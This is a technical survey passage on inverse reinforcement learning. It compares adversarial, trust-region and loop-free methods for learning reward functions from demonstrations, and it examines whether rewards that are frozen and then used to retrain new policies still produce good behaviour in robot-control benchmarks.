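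A chessboard example shows what decomposability prevents. Suppose a piece has to move to a neighbouring square on every turn, so that it alternates between black and white squares. Adding a positive number k to both g and h on the black squares, and subtracting γk from g on the white ones, leaves f unchanged on every move, so the difference cannot be detected from demonstrations. But g now favours black squares. If the new environment lets the piece stand still, a policy trained on g may settle on a black square. Letting the expert stand still in the original environment would have linked the two colours and ruled this out.

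Retraining in the same environment requires fewer assumptions. With an unrestricted f(s,a), the dynamics can be random and the true reward can depend on actions. The remaining assumptions are still demanding. The loop must reach its ideal end point, the discriminator must be accurate wherever a new policy may go, the expert must behave like an optimal policy with an entropy bonus, and retraining must use the same bonus.

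The end point matters because f is partly relative to the current policy before then. Setting AIRL's discriminator equal to the ideal one gives

f(s,a) = log π_E(a|s) + log(ρ_E(s) / ρ_π(s)),

where ρ(s) is the visitation of a state, summed over actions. The junction has only one state, so the second term is zero and an ideal discriminator finds the right reward in the first round, whatever the policy does. In longer tasks, the second term gives extra reward to states that the current policy visits less often than the expert does. Someone who freezes f halfway through a run also freezes this correction, although it was meant for a policy that no longer exists. Fu and colleagues' proof that their discriminator follows the maximum-likelihood gradient has a similar limit, since it requires the policy to be optimal for the current f.

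### Letting the policy keep up

Maximum-likelihood inverse reinforcement learning avoids the classifier and directly controls the error from incomplete policy training. Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022) propose a single-loop algorithm in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*. In each round, the algorithm computes Q for the current policy and reward, then sets the next policy's action probabilities proportional to exp Q(s,a). It then samples one trajectory from the expert and one from the new policy, and takes a small step in the reward parameters along the difference between the two trajectories' reward gradients.

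At the junction, this is identical to dual ascent, because a single policy step solves a one-step problem completely. In longer tasks, the policy lags behind. Let e_k be the error in Q at round k, compared with the optimal policy for the current reward. Zeng and colleagues show that

e_k ≤ γe_{k−1} + c·(size of the last reward step),

where c is a constant. Each policy step removes some of the old error, and each reward step adds some new error. With reward steps of constant size, the bound settles at c/(1−γ) times that size, or 100c times for γ = 0.99. So the policy may lag by the equivalent of many reward updates, but smaller reward steps reduce the lag in proportion.

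This argument depends on starting each round from the previous round's policy. If training restarted from a random policy after every reward step, each round would begin with a large error, and a single policy step might remove only 1% of it.

For a run of K rounds with reward steps proportional to 1/√K, the bounds on two averages over the run shrink at a rate of 1/√K: the largest difference in log action probability between the co-trained policy and the optimal policy for the current reward, and the squared gradient of the likelihood. Making either bound ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many rounds.

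The average difference between policies bears on retraining, because a new policy trained to completion on the current reward would become the optimal policy for that reward. The theorem therefore predicts that the co-trained and retrained policies will eventually be close, even when the reward is a neural network. But it doesn't guarantee that either will resemble the expert. A small gradient means only that the reward is near a stationary point, which might be a poor local optimum unless the reward is linear in known features.

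The proof also assumes exact values of Q, rewards that change smoothly with their parameters, and an environment in which the starting state's influence fades over time under every policy. In their experiments, Zeng and colleagues replace the exact policy step with a few updates of soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm that includes an entropy bonus. In one test, they transferred a reward learned on a simulated four-legged ant to an ant with disabled legs. The reward was still useful, but the new policy scored 188, compared with 320 for a policy trained on the ground-truth reward.

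### A guarantee for the retrained policy

In *Convergence of a model-free entropy-regularized inverse reinforcement learning algorithm*, Renard, Schlaginhaufen and colleagues (2024) prove a result about retraining itself. Their primal-dual algorithm uses a similar loop but estimates Q and the feature counts from a finite number of simulated episodes. It returns the average of all the rewards in the run, a choice that the game analysis of full re-solves also supports.

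On the order of 1/ε² samples are enough for the expert to be within ε of optimal, in expectation, under the averaged reward. On the order of 1/ε⁴ are enough for the optimal policy under that reward to be within ε of the expert's policy in every state, measured by total variation distance. At a junction with two roads, this distance is the difference in how often the two policies take the main road. Reducing it from 0.1 to 0.01 could take 10,000 times as many samples.

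The fourth power arises because small differences in behaviour have little effect on returns. The expert's shortfall under the reward is proportional to the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the expert's policy and the optimal one, which grows at least as fast as the square of the total variation. A policy that takes the main road 70% of the time differs from the expert by 0.1 in total variation but only 0.026 in KL divergence. To guarantee that the policies are within ε of each other in total variation, the algorithm has to reduce the shortfall to about ε².

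Both bounds also contain an error that more samples can't remove, which arises when no available reward makes the expert optimal. Renard and colleagues limit the sum of the absolute feature weights to 1. The junction has a single feature, so the largest possible reward gap is 1, and with an entropy bonus of weight 1 this produces a 73/27 policy at best. Under that reward, the expert falls short of optimal by about 0.013. The bound on the policy contains the square root of this shortfall, about 0.11, so even a small shortfall matters. A weaker entropy bonus or a larger feature would remove the error in this case.

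The other conditions restrict the result to small problems. States and actions must be finite, and the reward must be linear. A simulator must also be able to start from any state and action, because the algorithm re-estimates Q for every state-action pair in every round. The retraining bound also requires the expert to visit every state. Renard and colleagues leave benchmark tests to future work.

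### Limiting the reward step

Small reward steps make Zeng and colleagues' method converge on average, but any individual step may still make the fit to the expert worse. Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, aim to rule this out. Up to a constant, the log-likelihood of the expert's behaviour is the expert's return minus the optimal policy's return, both under the learned reward and including any entropy bonus. Evaluating this for a new reward would require a new optimal policy, so they substitute the old one:

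ℓ_old(θ) = J(π_E,r_θ) − J(π_old,r_θ),

where θ stands for the reward parameters and J for the expected return. This surrogate has the same value and the same slope as the true likelihood at the old reward. Chen and colleagues then prove that the true likelihood of a new reward is at least

ℓ_old(θ) − CΔ,

where Δ is the largest change in the reward of any state–action pair and C is a constant. Maximising this lower bound can't decrease the likelihood, provided that each policy is exactly optimal, the set of actions is finite and the rewards are bounded.

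The guarantee is correct but has little content because C is so large. With two actions, rewards between −1 and 1, and γ = 0.99, C is about 1.1 billion. Changing rewards by at most Δ can raise the surrogate by at most 2Δ/(1−γ), which is 200Δ, so the penalty always outweighs the gain. This holds for any discount and any number of actions, since C is always greater than 2/(1−γ). The exact procedure therefore never changes the reward, and the likelihood stays constant. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that C is often too large and that the bound can peak at the old reward, but they do not address the second problem.

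Their practical algorithm, proximal inverse reward optimisation (PIRO), also uses a penalty, but it replaces Δ with the square root of the summed squared reward changes on sampled data, and the constant with an adjustable coefficient. The coefficient rises when the reward has changed more than a target amount and falls when it has changed less. In each iteration, PIRO trains the policy with several rounds of SAC, then takes several gradient steps on the reward. The monotonic guarantee does not cover the adjustable coefficient or the inexact policy.

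The case for PIRO is thus mostly empirical. With one demonstration per task, the policy it trained alongside the reward averaged 5,967 over five runs on the ant task, compared with 5,383 for maximum-likelihood inverse reinforcement learning and 5,926 for the expert. In the largest of three mazes, it scored 8.8, compared with 11.5 for the expert and at most 3.4 for any other method. Chen and colleagues also trained policies on a learned reward in a lunar lander simulation with added wind, and these policies usually landed.

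### Limiting the policy step and correcting the reward

Diwan and colleagues' trust-region inverse reinforcement learning (TRIRL) instead updates the policy first, by a limited amount, and then finds the reward for which the updated policy is optimal.

The method starts with a reward r and a policy π_old that is optimal for r plus an entropy bonus. Let L(s,a) = log(ρ_E/ρ_π) be the log visitation ratio for that policy, which a discriminator can estimate. The provisional new reward is a weighted mixture,

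r̃ = (1−ε)r + εβL,

where ε is the step size and β sets how strongly the objective favours matching the expert over entropy. Diwan and colleagues show that this update points uphill on the dual objective, so a small enough step improves it.

Next, the policy trains on r̃ while staying close to π_old. A constraint on the KL divergence between the two policies has the same effect as a penalty with a suitable weight η, where a tighter constraint means a larger η. In every state, the policy then maximises the expected value of

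r̃(s,a) − log π(a|s) − η(log π(a|s) − log π_old(a|s)),

added up over the episode. The term −log π now appears 1+η times. Dividing everything by 1+η leaves the best policy unchanged and gives an ordinary problem with an entropy bonus of weight 1 and the reward

(r̃ + η log π_old) / (1+η).

The last step uses the same fact as AIRL. Since π_old is optimal for r, its log probabilities equal r plus a shaping term, and shaping doesn't affect the best policy. Replacing log π_old with r and substituting the definition of r̃ gives

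r_new = (1 − ε/(1+η))r + (ε/(1+η))βL.

This is the original update with a smaller step, ε/(1+η). The new policy is optimal for r̃, the reward after the large step, only among policies near the previous one, but it is optimal for r_new among all policies. The algorithm therefore discards r̃ and keeps r_new, so the next round again starts with a reward and a policy that is optimal for it.

The junction example uses β = 9, ε = 0.1 and η = 1, and starts with a reward of zero and a 50/50 policy. The log visitation ratio differs by ln 4 = 1.386 between the roads, so the provisional reward gap is 0.1 × 9 × 1.386 = 1.248. Training to convergence on that reward would raise the probability of choosing the higher-reward road to 77.7%. With the penalty, it rises only to 65.1%, which is exactly the optimal policy for a gap of 0.624. The corrected step of 0.05 gives the same gap, since 0.05 × 9 × 1.386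 = 0.624.

| Round | Reward gap | Policy takes main road | Gap in log visitation ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 50.0% | 1.386 |
| 1 | 0.624 | 65.1% | 0.762 |
| 2 | 0.936 | 71.8% | 0.451 |
| 3 | 1.092 | 74.9% | 0.295 |
| Limit | 1.248 | 77.7% | 0.139 |

The limit isn't quite 80% because β is finite, so the objective trades a little accuracy for entropy. A larger β brings the limit closer to the expert.

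The last column is the logit gap of an ideal discriminator, which GAIL-style training would use directly as the reward. This gap shrinks as the policy improves. TRIRL accumulates these logits into a reward that persists. A new policy trained on the frozen reward from any row, with the same entropy bonus, would therefore reach the percentage in that row. AIRL's theory guarantees this only for the end point.

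The theorem also gives a reason to carry the policy over from one round to the next. Training starts from zero reward and a uniformly random policy, and each later pair of reward and policy is optimal because the previous pair was. If the policy were reset midway, this argument would fail unless the new policy was trained to convergence on the current reward before the next reward step.

### Where practical TRIRL departs from the theorem

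In a small grid world, Diwan and colleagues could calculate visitations exactly and solve each policy problem with soft value iteration. The algorithm recovered the expert's policy exactly, and its dual objective improved steadily. Continuous control tasks require several approximations.

A classifier trained on finite data estimates the log visitation ratio, so its errors carry over into the reward. Diwan and colleagues want the classifier to be as accurate as possible, whereas a near-perfect discriminator typically makes GAIL fail. On the ant task, TRIRL performed well across a wide range of ratios of discriminator to policy updates.

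The exact reward is a weighted sum of every discriminator since the start of training. Storing them all would take too much memory, so the practical version stores only the most recent ones and fits a single network to the older part of the reward. That network is only approximate, but its weight shrinks as training continues. With an effective step of 0.05, the weight falls to about 8% after 50 further rounds.

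The policy update departs further from the theorem, which assumes an exactly optimal policy under one constraint on the average KL divergence, with a single η. The main version uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an approximate algorithm, and enforces a separate limit in every state. Different states therefore have different values of η, and this version applies the largest one in the batch to the whole reward. Using the largest η makes the reward step smaller and safer, but the policy is no longer guaranteed to be optimal for the corrected reward. A simpler version adds a KL penalty with a preset η. This is closer to the theorem, but it did poorly on the harder robot tasks because it constrains the policy less firmly.

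Even the exact algorithm does not resolve the shaping ambiguity, so the theorem does not show how quickly a new policy can learn from the final reward or whether that reward still works under different dynamics.

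## Experiments with rewards fixed before any policy training

Dual ascent, GAIL and related methods learn a reward by comparing the expert with a policy that is still training. Other methods learn a reward from the demonstrations, freeze it, and only then start ordinary reinforcement learning. They don't have to alternate between reward and policy updates, but they also can't use the policy's mistakes as examples of bad behaviour when training the reward network, so they need a substitute.

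### Rewards that measure closeness to the data

Random expert distillation, which Ruohan Wang and colleagues introduced in 2019, aims to give low reward to anything unlike the demonstrations. It uses two neural networks. One has random weights that never change, and the other learns to predict its output. Because the second network trains only on the expert's state–action pairs, its predictions are accurate near the demonstrations and usually poor elsewhere. The reward is high where the prediction error is low.

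*Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (Diwan, Urain and colleagues, 2025) estimates the expert's data distribution more directly. It trains an energy function to rate how typical a movement is of the expert. A movement is a pair of successive states, so the method doesn't need the expert's actions. Training adds random noise to the expert's movements and fits a network whose gradient points from each noisy movement back towards the original.

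The reward's usefulness depends on the amount of noise. Suppose the expert's movements lie at 0 on some scale and an untrained policy's lie at 10. With noise of standard deviation 1, fewer than 0.3% of the noisy samples are more than 3 away from the expert, so the network has practically no training data at 10 and its output there is arbitrary. With a standard deviation of 10, about a third of the samples are more than 10 away from the expert, so the reward can usefully guide the untrained policy. But this much noise also blurs the reward, which then hardly distinguishes a perfect movement from a nearly perfect one.

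NEAR therefore learns energy functions for a series of noise levels before policy training begins. Policy training starts with the function for the highest noise level, switches to one for a lower level when the average return has risen by a set percentage, and switches back if the return falls. So the reward isn't strictly fixed, because the policy's progress determines which function applies.

Diwan and colleagues compared NEAR with adversarial motion priors (AMP), a 2021 method whose discriminator trains alongside the policy, as in GAIL, but scores pairs of successive states. They trained a simulated humanoid to imitate motion-capture clips, running each method five times on each motion. Pose error is the average difference in body position after aligning the humanoid's motion with the clip in time. Smoothness is measured by spectral arc length, and values closer to the expert's are better.

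| Motion (clips) | Pose error, NEAR | Pose error, AMP | Smoothness, NEAR | Smoothness, AMP | Smoothness, expert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walking (74) | 0.51 | 0.51 | −7.52 | −8.78 | −5.40 |
| Running (26) | 0.62 | 0.65 | −7.24 | −9.71 | −3.79 |
| Left punch (19) | 0.37 | 0.32 | −6.87 | −9.93 | −1.73 |
| Crane pose (3) | 0.94 | 0.82 | −6.60 | −8.10 | −12.28 |
| Mummy walk (1) | 0.66 | 0.41 | −4.72 | −13.84 | −4.71 |
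| Spin kick (1) | 0.78 | 0.58 | −5.59 | −3.16 | −3.39 |

AMP had lower pose error on four of the six motions, and NEAR matched the expert's smoothness more closely on four. NEAR did worst on pose error when it had only one clip. Diwan and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of estimating a distribution from so little data, whereas a discriminator only has to separate two sets of samples. In tests that added a hand-written reward for reaching a target, NEAR earned a higher task return than AMP when walking (2.75 against 2.23) and running (1.74 against −0.15). Later benchmarks also compare NEAR with trust-region inverse reinforcement learning.

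In an ablation that used one noise level throughout instead of switching, pose errors for walking and running were about the same. The error on the crane pose rose from 0.94 to 1.38, although the single-level runs varied a lot. At the narrower noise levels, the return often dropped right after a switch, because the new reward was poorly defined for some of the policy's movements. Adding an unchanging task reward made the later stages of training more predictable.

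### Reusing a frozen reward for another task

A fixed reward is useful to animators and roboticists because they can reuse it without the original motion data. AMP needs that data each time because it trains a new discriminator for every policy. In *SMP*, Mu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) train a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from data, on the motion data once. The frozen model then serves as a reward for any number of tasks. The researchers derived 100 style-specific rewards from one model covering 100 walking styles, without further training.

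To score a policy, score-matching motion priors (SMP) add known noise to its recent motion and have the diffusion model predict that noise. The prediction is accurate if the motion resembles the data. *Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control* gives the reward as

r = exp(−(κ/3) · Σₖ eₖ/μₖ),

where eₖ is the prediction error at each of three noise levels, μₖ is the running mean of that error and κ sets how sharply the reward falls. The running mean depends on the policy, so the reward's scale can change during training even though the diffusion model stays the same.

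In *FMP*, Cheng, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2026) ran a comparison close to a retraining test. Their method, flow-matching motion prior (FMP), also uses a frozen generative model. It adds some noise to the robot's last 0.2 seconds of motion, reconstructs a more natural version, and rewards the policy for staying close to that version. It also normalises errors by a running mean, which it freezes after an initial phase so that the reward function stays fixed afterwards.

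Cheng and colleagues trained a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid to walk to a goal and to follow steering commands. In one condition, they froze the final AMP discriminator from one task and used it to train a policy for the other. The table shows how far the resulting motion was from recorded human motion, as a multiple of the distance within the recordings. Each figure is a mean over three seeds, and lower is better.

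| Reward for natural motion | Goal reaching | Steering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None, task reward only | 233 | 193 |
| AMP, updated with the policy | 1.91 | 2.24 |
| AMP, frozen after the other task | 316 | 253 |
| SMP, frozen | 5.84 | 4.11 |
| FMP, frozen | 5.42 | 4.04 |

The updated discriminator gave the most natural motion while it was being updated, but once frozen it was no better than having no such reward. The two frozen generative models were useful for both tasks. These results are strong evidence that a reward from an alternating run can depend on the policy it trained with. However, the task changed along with the policy, so the experiment doesn't test retraining alone, and the frozen AMP results varied widely between seeds (316 ± 207).

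In a harder test, the robot had to return tennis balls, and the task reward applied only around the moment of contact. None of the three methods learned the task until its model also received the time and place of the intended hit. With that information, policies trained with the frozen rewards, FMP and SMP, struck 81% and 80% of balls, while those trained with AMP struck 59%. AMP's motion was again closer to the recordings.

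A policy trained on a fixed reward may also fail to learn every kind of behaviour that the reward allows. FMP builds its reference motion from what the robot is already doing, so it tends to reinforce that behaviour. With little blurring, most tennis policies settled on the forehand and rarely played the backhand when commanded to. More blurring reduced this imbalance.

### Fixed labels without a fixed reward

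SQIL, which Reddy and colleagues introduced in 2019, seems to use the simplest fixed reward. It assigns a reward of 1 to every transition in the expert's data and 0 to every transition the learner collects, then runs ordinary value-based reinforcement learning on a mixture of the two.

However, the label depends on who produced the data, not on what happened. If the learner drives down the main road exactly as the expert did, it gets 0 and the expert gets 1. With equal amounts of both kinds of data, the average label for a state–action pair is

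ρ_E / (ρ_E + ρ_L),

where ρ_E and ρ_L are how often the pair occurs in the expert's and the learner's data. This is the formula for GAIL's ideal discriminator, so although the labels never change, the reward they amount to does. As with GAIL, it stops favouring the expert's choice just when the learner has mastered it.

Swamy and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Barde and colleagues in which SQIL's performance degraded sharply during training. Swamy and colleagues attribute this to SQIL's hard-coded labels, which act as a fixed discriminator. Their algorithm, AdRIL, is similar but updates the discriminator as the policy's trajectories change, which should avoid the collapse. SQIL's failure is therefore weak evidence against fixed rewards in general, because a reward function that gives the same behaviour the same score, whoever produced it, doesn't have this problem.

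### Loop-free inverse reinforcement learning

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, try to recover the reward that the expert was maximising, which closeness to the data does not provide. Their method starts from the usual model of an expert with an entropy bonus. If the bonus has weight ε, then

log π_E(a|s) = (Q(s,a) − V(s))/ε + constant.

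Now let the action be continuous, such as a steering angle, and differentiate with respect to it. V(s) drops out because it doesn't depend on the action, which leaves

∇ₐ log π_E(a|s) = ∇ₐQ(s,a)/ε.

The left side is called the score, and a diffusion policy estimates it. The policy learns to turn noise into expert-like actions by predicting the noise that was added to expert actions. Near the expert's actions, the predicted noise approximates the score once it is rescaled and its sign is reversed. How Q changes with the action can therefore be estimated from demonstrations alone.

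The first stage trains a Q network to match these slopes. Suppose ε = 1 and the expert's steering angle a in some state follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 1 degree. The score is then −a, and integrating it gives Q = −a²/2 + b, where b is an unknown constant. Q is 2 lower for steering 2 degrees off than for going straight, whatever b is. A second term in the training objective makes Q higher for the expert's action than for slightly altered ones by a set margin. The method then estimates V, a soft maximum of Q over the actions of a reference policy, which is usually uniform.

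The second stage, calibration, has to choose b, which can be different in every state. If hats mark the uncalibrated estimates, the Bellman equation implies the following reward for a move from s to s′:

Q̂(s,a) + b(s) − γ(V̂(s′) + b(s′)).

The method picks the offsets that keep the squares of these rewards and of the offsets small and bring Q close to zero in states where the task has ended. It then re-estimates V from the calibrated Q.

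The third stage computes r = Q(s,a) − γV(s′) for recorded transitions and fits a reward network to these values. The transitions include those in the expert's demonstrations and in a data set from the reference policy. No stage trains a policy by reinforcement learning.

The offsets enter the reward as b(s) − γb(s′), which is potential-based shaping with Φ = −b. The demonstrations therefore can't determine the offsets, and in theory the offsets shouldn't affect which policy is best. Yet when Chen and colleagues removed the offset, performance fell on every task they tested. The uncalibrated reward may have been harder for a new policy to learn from, or nonzero values at the end of the task may have changed which policy was best. The ablation doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

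### Testing the loop-free rewards

Chen and colleagues compared their method with eight others, including AIRL, maximum-likelihood inverse reinforcement learning and two adversarial methods with diffusion-based discriminators. They averaged all results over five runs. The tasks were three mazes, a simulated kitchen with four subtasks, a robot hand that turns a pen, and Push-T, in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into place.

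| Task | Demonstrations | How they tested the reward | Fastest baseline | Loop-free | Speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small maze | 2,000 | Trained a policy | 1.38 h | 0.43 h | 3.2× |
| Medium maze | 2,000 | Trained a policy | 2.65 h | 1.07 h | 2.5× |
| Large maze | 2,000 | Trained a policy | 3.05 h | 1.80 h | 1.7× |
| Kitchen | 19 | Trained a policy | 3.33 h | 1.87 h | 1.8× |
| Push-T | 200 | Classified trajectories | 1.57 h | 0.62 h | 2.5× |
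| Pen | 200 | Classified trajectories | 3.79 h | 1.71 h | 2.2× |

The speed-up is roughly two- to threefold, and larger if a diffusion policy is already available. The loop-free times include training the diffusion policy but appear to leave out the reinforcement learning run that trains a policy on the finished reward. Most of the baselines already have a policy when they finish, so the speed-up is smaller for someone who needs a policy as well as a reward.

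On the mazes and the kitchen, new policies trained on the loop-free reward had the best or nearly the best results in most settings. However, they reached the goal in only 39% of attempts in the medium maze and 31% in the large one, compared with 98% in the small one.

For Push-T and the pen, Chen and colleagues trained no policy in the main comparison. They collected equal numbers of good and bad trajectories and measured how often the reward distinguished them. They also compared the learned and ground-truth rewards on the same state–action samples from all six tasks and found an average rank correlation of 0.85, compared with 0.76 for the best baseline. These checks are useful, but they are much easier to pass than a training run. A reward can rank every recorded trajectory correctly and still have a serious error in a state that none of them visits, and reinforcement learning searches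 for high-scoring states.

The method was also sensitive to the margin between expert and altered actions. Halving it cut success in the small maze from 98% to 57%, and doubling it cut success to 61%. A designer who doesn't know the right margin would have to train a policy on each candidate reward and compare the results, which is a slow, manual version of the loop.

### A state that the demonstrations never show

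The main objection to fixing a reward in advance is that it may be wrong where there is no data. Suppose the junction from the earlier examples has a third exit, a bridge that is closed for repairs but still has an 80 km/h sign. No demonstration includes it. The main road has a limit of 50 km/h and the side street 30 km/h, and the reward that reproduces the expert's 80/20 split is ln 4 = 1.386 higher for the main road than for the side street. If the network has fitted a straight line through these two points, the extra 30 km/h makes the bridge's reward 1.5 × 1.386 = 2.079 higher than the main road's.

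With an entropy bonus of weight 1, a policy trained on this reward takes the bridge about 8 times as often as the main road (e^2.079 ≈ 8), or 86% of the time. Further training won't help, because the policy is already optimal for this reward.

If the reward were updated during policy training, the updates would use data from the bridge. Suppose dual ascent updates the reward with step size 1 and can adjust each road's reward separately. The expert never takes the bridge, so every update lowers the bridge's reward by the fraction of the policy's trips that cross it.

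| Updates | Reward for the bridge | Policy takes bridge | Policy takes main road |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.86 | 86% | 11% |
| 1 | 0.99 | 59% | 35% |
| 2 | 0.40 | 35% | 59% |
| 3 | 0.05 | 24% | 69% |

In a long task, a much smaller error can do as much damage. In Swamy and colleagues' LOOP example, the goal is to spend time in one state, but a wrong action can lead to another state that never appears in the demonstrations. If a learned reward gives 1.0 per step in the right state and 1.1 in the unfamiliar one, a policy that spends 100 steps in the unfamiliar state collects 110 instead of 100 and fails completely at the real task.

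How exposed a fixed reward is depends on how it treats unfamiliar states. Random expert distillation, NEAR and SMP are designed to give them low scores, so the bridge would get a high reward only if the network made a mistake. But a good route the expert never drove also scores badly. The loop-free method is more exposed because its Q network trains only on expert actions and slightly altered versions of them. When the third stage computes rewards for the reference policy's transitions, it therefore relies on values the network has extrapolated. Its results got worse with fewer demonstrations, as we would expect.

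Updating the reward does not fully solve the problem either, because the policy can reach new states before the reward network has been trained on them. In *FM-IRL*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) update a flow-matching discriminator along with the policy, but warn that such an expressive model can overfit the expert's data and give misleading rewards elsewhere. They therefore penalise the policy for straying from actions that the model rates as expert-like. On a task where a robot arm picks up a block, three of the four penalty strengths they tried clearly beat having no penalty. The same penalty could protect a policy trained on a fixed reward, as could an ensemble of reward networks that lowers the reward where its members disagree.

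Fixed rewards also have an advantage that the bridge example leaves out. They give the policy a constant target, so reward changes never make its value estimates out of date. NEAR's return drops after each switch between rewards, which shows that changing the target can lower returns even when every reward in the series comes from the same data.

A frozen network also can't forget what it has learned. Once an updated reward has driven the policy away from the bridge, no new data arrive from there, so later updates made to fit other roads may raise the bridge's reward again without anyone noticing. AMP's failure after freezing is consistent with this drift, although the experiment didn't test for it.

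Finally, with a fixed reward, co-trained and retraining performance should be the same apart from random variation, provided that nothing in the reward depends on the policy's progress. The first policy has already trained from scratch on the final reward, so training another repeats the same process. If the reward for the bridge is too high, the first policy is likely to drive there and reveal the error.

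## Benchmark experiments that freeze the reward and retrain

The success of a policy trained alongside the reward is weak evidence about the final reward, so researchers use a freeze-and-retrain test. After the alternating updates end, they freeze the reward, train a new policy on it, and score that policy on the ground-truth reward. The new policy gets a new random seed, which determines its starting weights and random choices during training.

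### What a low score can mean

A flawed reward or a weak optimiser (the reinforcement learning algorithm that trains the new policy) may cause a low retraining score. Scoring both the new policy and the co-trained policy on the frozen reward, including any entropy bonus, helps to identify the cause. Suppose the co-trained policy scores 900. If the new policy scores 950 but does worse at the real task, the reward is higher for the worse behaviour, and a better optimiser won't help. If the new policy scores only 600, the optimiser has failed to find a policy that scores as well as the co-trained one. The reward could still be wrong in this second case, since nobody has yet found its optimum.

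Longer training is another useful check. If the new policy catches up after three times as many steps, the reward was probably right but poorly shaped, which slowed learning without lowering final performance.

A high score shows that this algorithm can learn the task from the reward, given these starting states and dynamics. The reward could still be useless under other conditions. For example, the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities can be useless as a reward once the roads have changed.

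Results can vary by chance both when the reward is learned and when a new policy is trained on it. If only one new policy is trained per reward, a poor result could come from a bad reward or an unlucky retraining run. Training several new policies on each of several frozen rewards would distinguish the two.

Readers also can't always tell which policy produced a published score. Chen and colleagues present the main results for their PIRO algorithm as evidence of "reward recovery" as well as imitation, but the scores appear to come from policies trained alongside the reward.

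### Early tests with AIRL

Fu and colleagues tested AIRL's rewards by training new policies in changed environments. They first used small random environments with 16 states and four actions, where they could compute everything exactly. AIRL recovered the true reward, up to a constant, when its learned reward depended only on the state, and a shaped reward when it also depended on the action. After the researchers changed the transition probabilities, the state-only reward still produced the best policy, but the state-action reward produced a policy only slightly better than random.

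The second test was a maze in which the agent had to go left around a wall during reward learning and right around it afterwards. Only AIRL with a state-only reward consistently produced new policies that reached the goal. Rewards that depended on actions encouraged the old route, which was now blocked.

In the third test, the expert was a simulated four-legged "ant" that ran forwards, and the new policy had to control an ant with two shrunken, disabled front legs. Over five runs, policies trained on the state-only AIRL reward averaged 130.3, about 41% of the 315.5 that the same optimiser averaged with the ground-truth reward. The policy that GAIL had learned on the intact ant did much worse, scoring −58.8 when the researchers transferred it without further training.

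These tests changed the dynamics and restarted the policy at the same time, so they don't show how much performance AIRL would have lost from restarting alone. The state-only reward transferred better than an unrestricted one, but it produced a worse policy for the original robot. On Half Cheetah, a simulated running robot, the policy trained alongside the reward scored 892 with a state-only reward and 1,840 with an unrestricted one, while the expert scored 1,811.

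### f-IRL and successful retraining

Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020), in *f-IRL*, tested retraining in the original environment and mostly succeeded. Their method tries to make the policy visit each state as often as the expert does. It can use several measures of the distance between the two distributions. For one of them, the forward KL divergence, the reward parameters θ move in the direction

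(1/αT) · cov( Σₜ ρ_E(sₜ)/ρ_π(sₜ), Σₜ ∇r_θ(sₜ) ),

where α is the weight of the entropy bonus, T is the length of an episode and the covariance is over the policy's trajectories. Trajectories that spend more time than average in states the policy neglects have a high first sum, so the update raises the reward along them.

GAIL estimates a similar ratio of expert to policy visits, but calculates the reward from it. f-IRL uses the ratio only to update a separate reward network. When the policy matches the expert, the ratio is 1 everywhere, so the first sum is the same for every trajectory and the covariance is zero. f-IRL's reward then stops changing, whereas GAIL's takes the same value everywhere.

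The formula assumes that the policy is optimal for the current reward, as it would be after a full re-solve. Ni and colleagues instead continued training the previous policy, at least in their experiment with a simulated arm. Between reward updates, they trained it for ten episodes with SAC, kept its value estimates and reused old data. They then took two gradient steps on the reward.

In the retraining test, each method learned a reward from a single expert trajectory, and a new SAC policy was then trained to convergence on the final reward. The table compares f-IRL with a maximum-entropy method that uses the same optimiser. Scores are fractions of the expert's return, and f-IRL's scores are averaged over three distance measures. Hopper is a simulated robot with one leg, and Walker is one with two.

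| Task | f-IRL, co-trained | f-IRL, retrained | Maximum entropy, co-trained | Maximum entropy, retrained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Walker | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Half Cheetah | 0.94 | 1.02 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Ant | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.79 |

On Ant, the new policies did better than the co-trained ones, by a wide margin for the maximum-entropy method, plausibly because the co-trained policies were still adapting to the reward when the run ended, while the new ones trained to convergence. If so, continuing to train the co-trained policies on the frozen reward might have worked just as well, but the experiment didn't test this.

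AIRL did badly in the same study. Its co-trained policy scored 0.19 on Half Cheetah, and a new policy trained on its reward scored −0.03. Ni and colleagues didn't retrain on the other tasks because AIRL's co-trained scores there were close to zero, even after what they call "tremendous tuning". These results are weak evidence about AIRL's rewards in general, because a run that never produced a good policy probably didn't get close to its ideal end point.

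They also repeated the disabled-ant test, where f-IRL scored 141.1 and the maximum-entropy method 145.5. They compare these scores with 130.3 for AIRL and 315.5 for the ground-truth reward, which match Fu and colleagues' figures. They give −29.9 for GAIL, which matches Fu and colleagues' result for the maze instead of the ant, so it may be a copying error. Fu and colleagues also used a different optimiser, TRPO, so a lead of 10 or 15 points over AIRL means little. f-IRL still scored less than half as much as the ground-truth reward.

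### BC-IRL judges a reward by the policy it produces

Most methods raise the reward where the expert goes more often than the policy. *BC-IRL* (Szot, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) instead bases its reward update on how a small change in the reward would have changed the policy's last update, and whether the resulting policy would have acted more like the expert.

Let θ be the policy's parameters and ψ the reward's. The policy first takes a step of size α on the current reward:

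θ′ = θ + α∇_θ J(π_θ, r_ψ).

The method then measures the average squared difference L(θ′) between the new policy's actions and the expert's in the demonstrated states. Since θ′ depends on ψ, the chain rule gives the effect of the reward on this error,

∂L/∂ψ = (∂L/∂θ′) · (∂θ′/∂ψ),

and the reward parameters move in the direction that reduces it. The policy learns only from the reward, never directly from the expert's actions. Szot and colleagues take one policy step per reward update and continue from the previous policy, because training a good one from scratch each time would take many steps on complex tasks.

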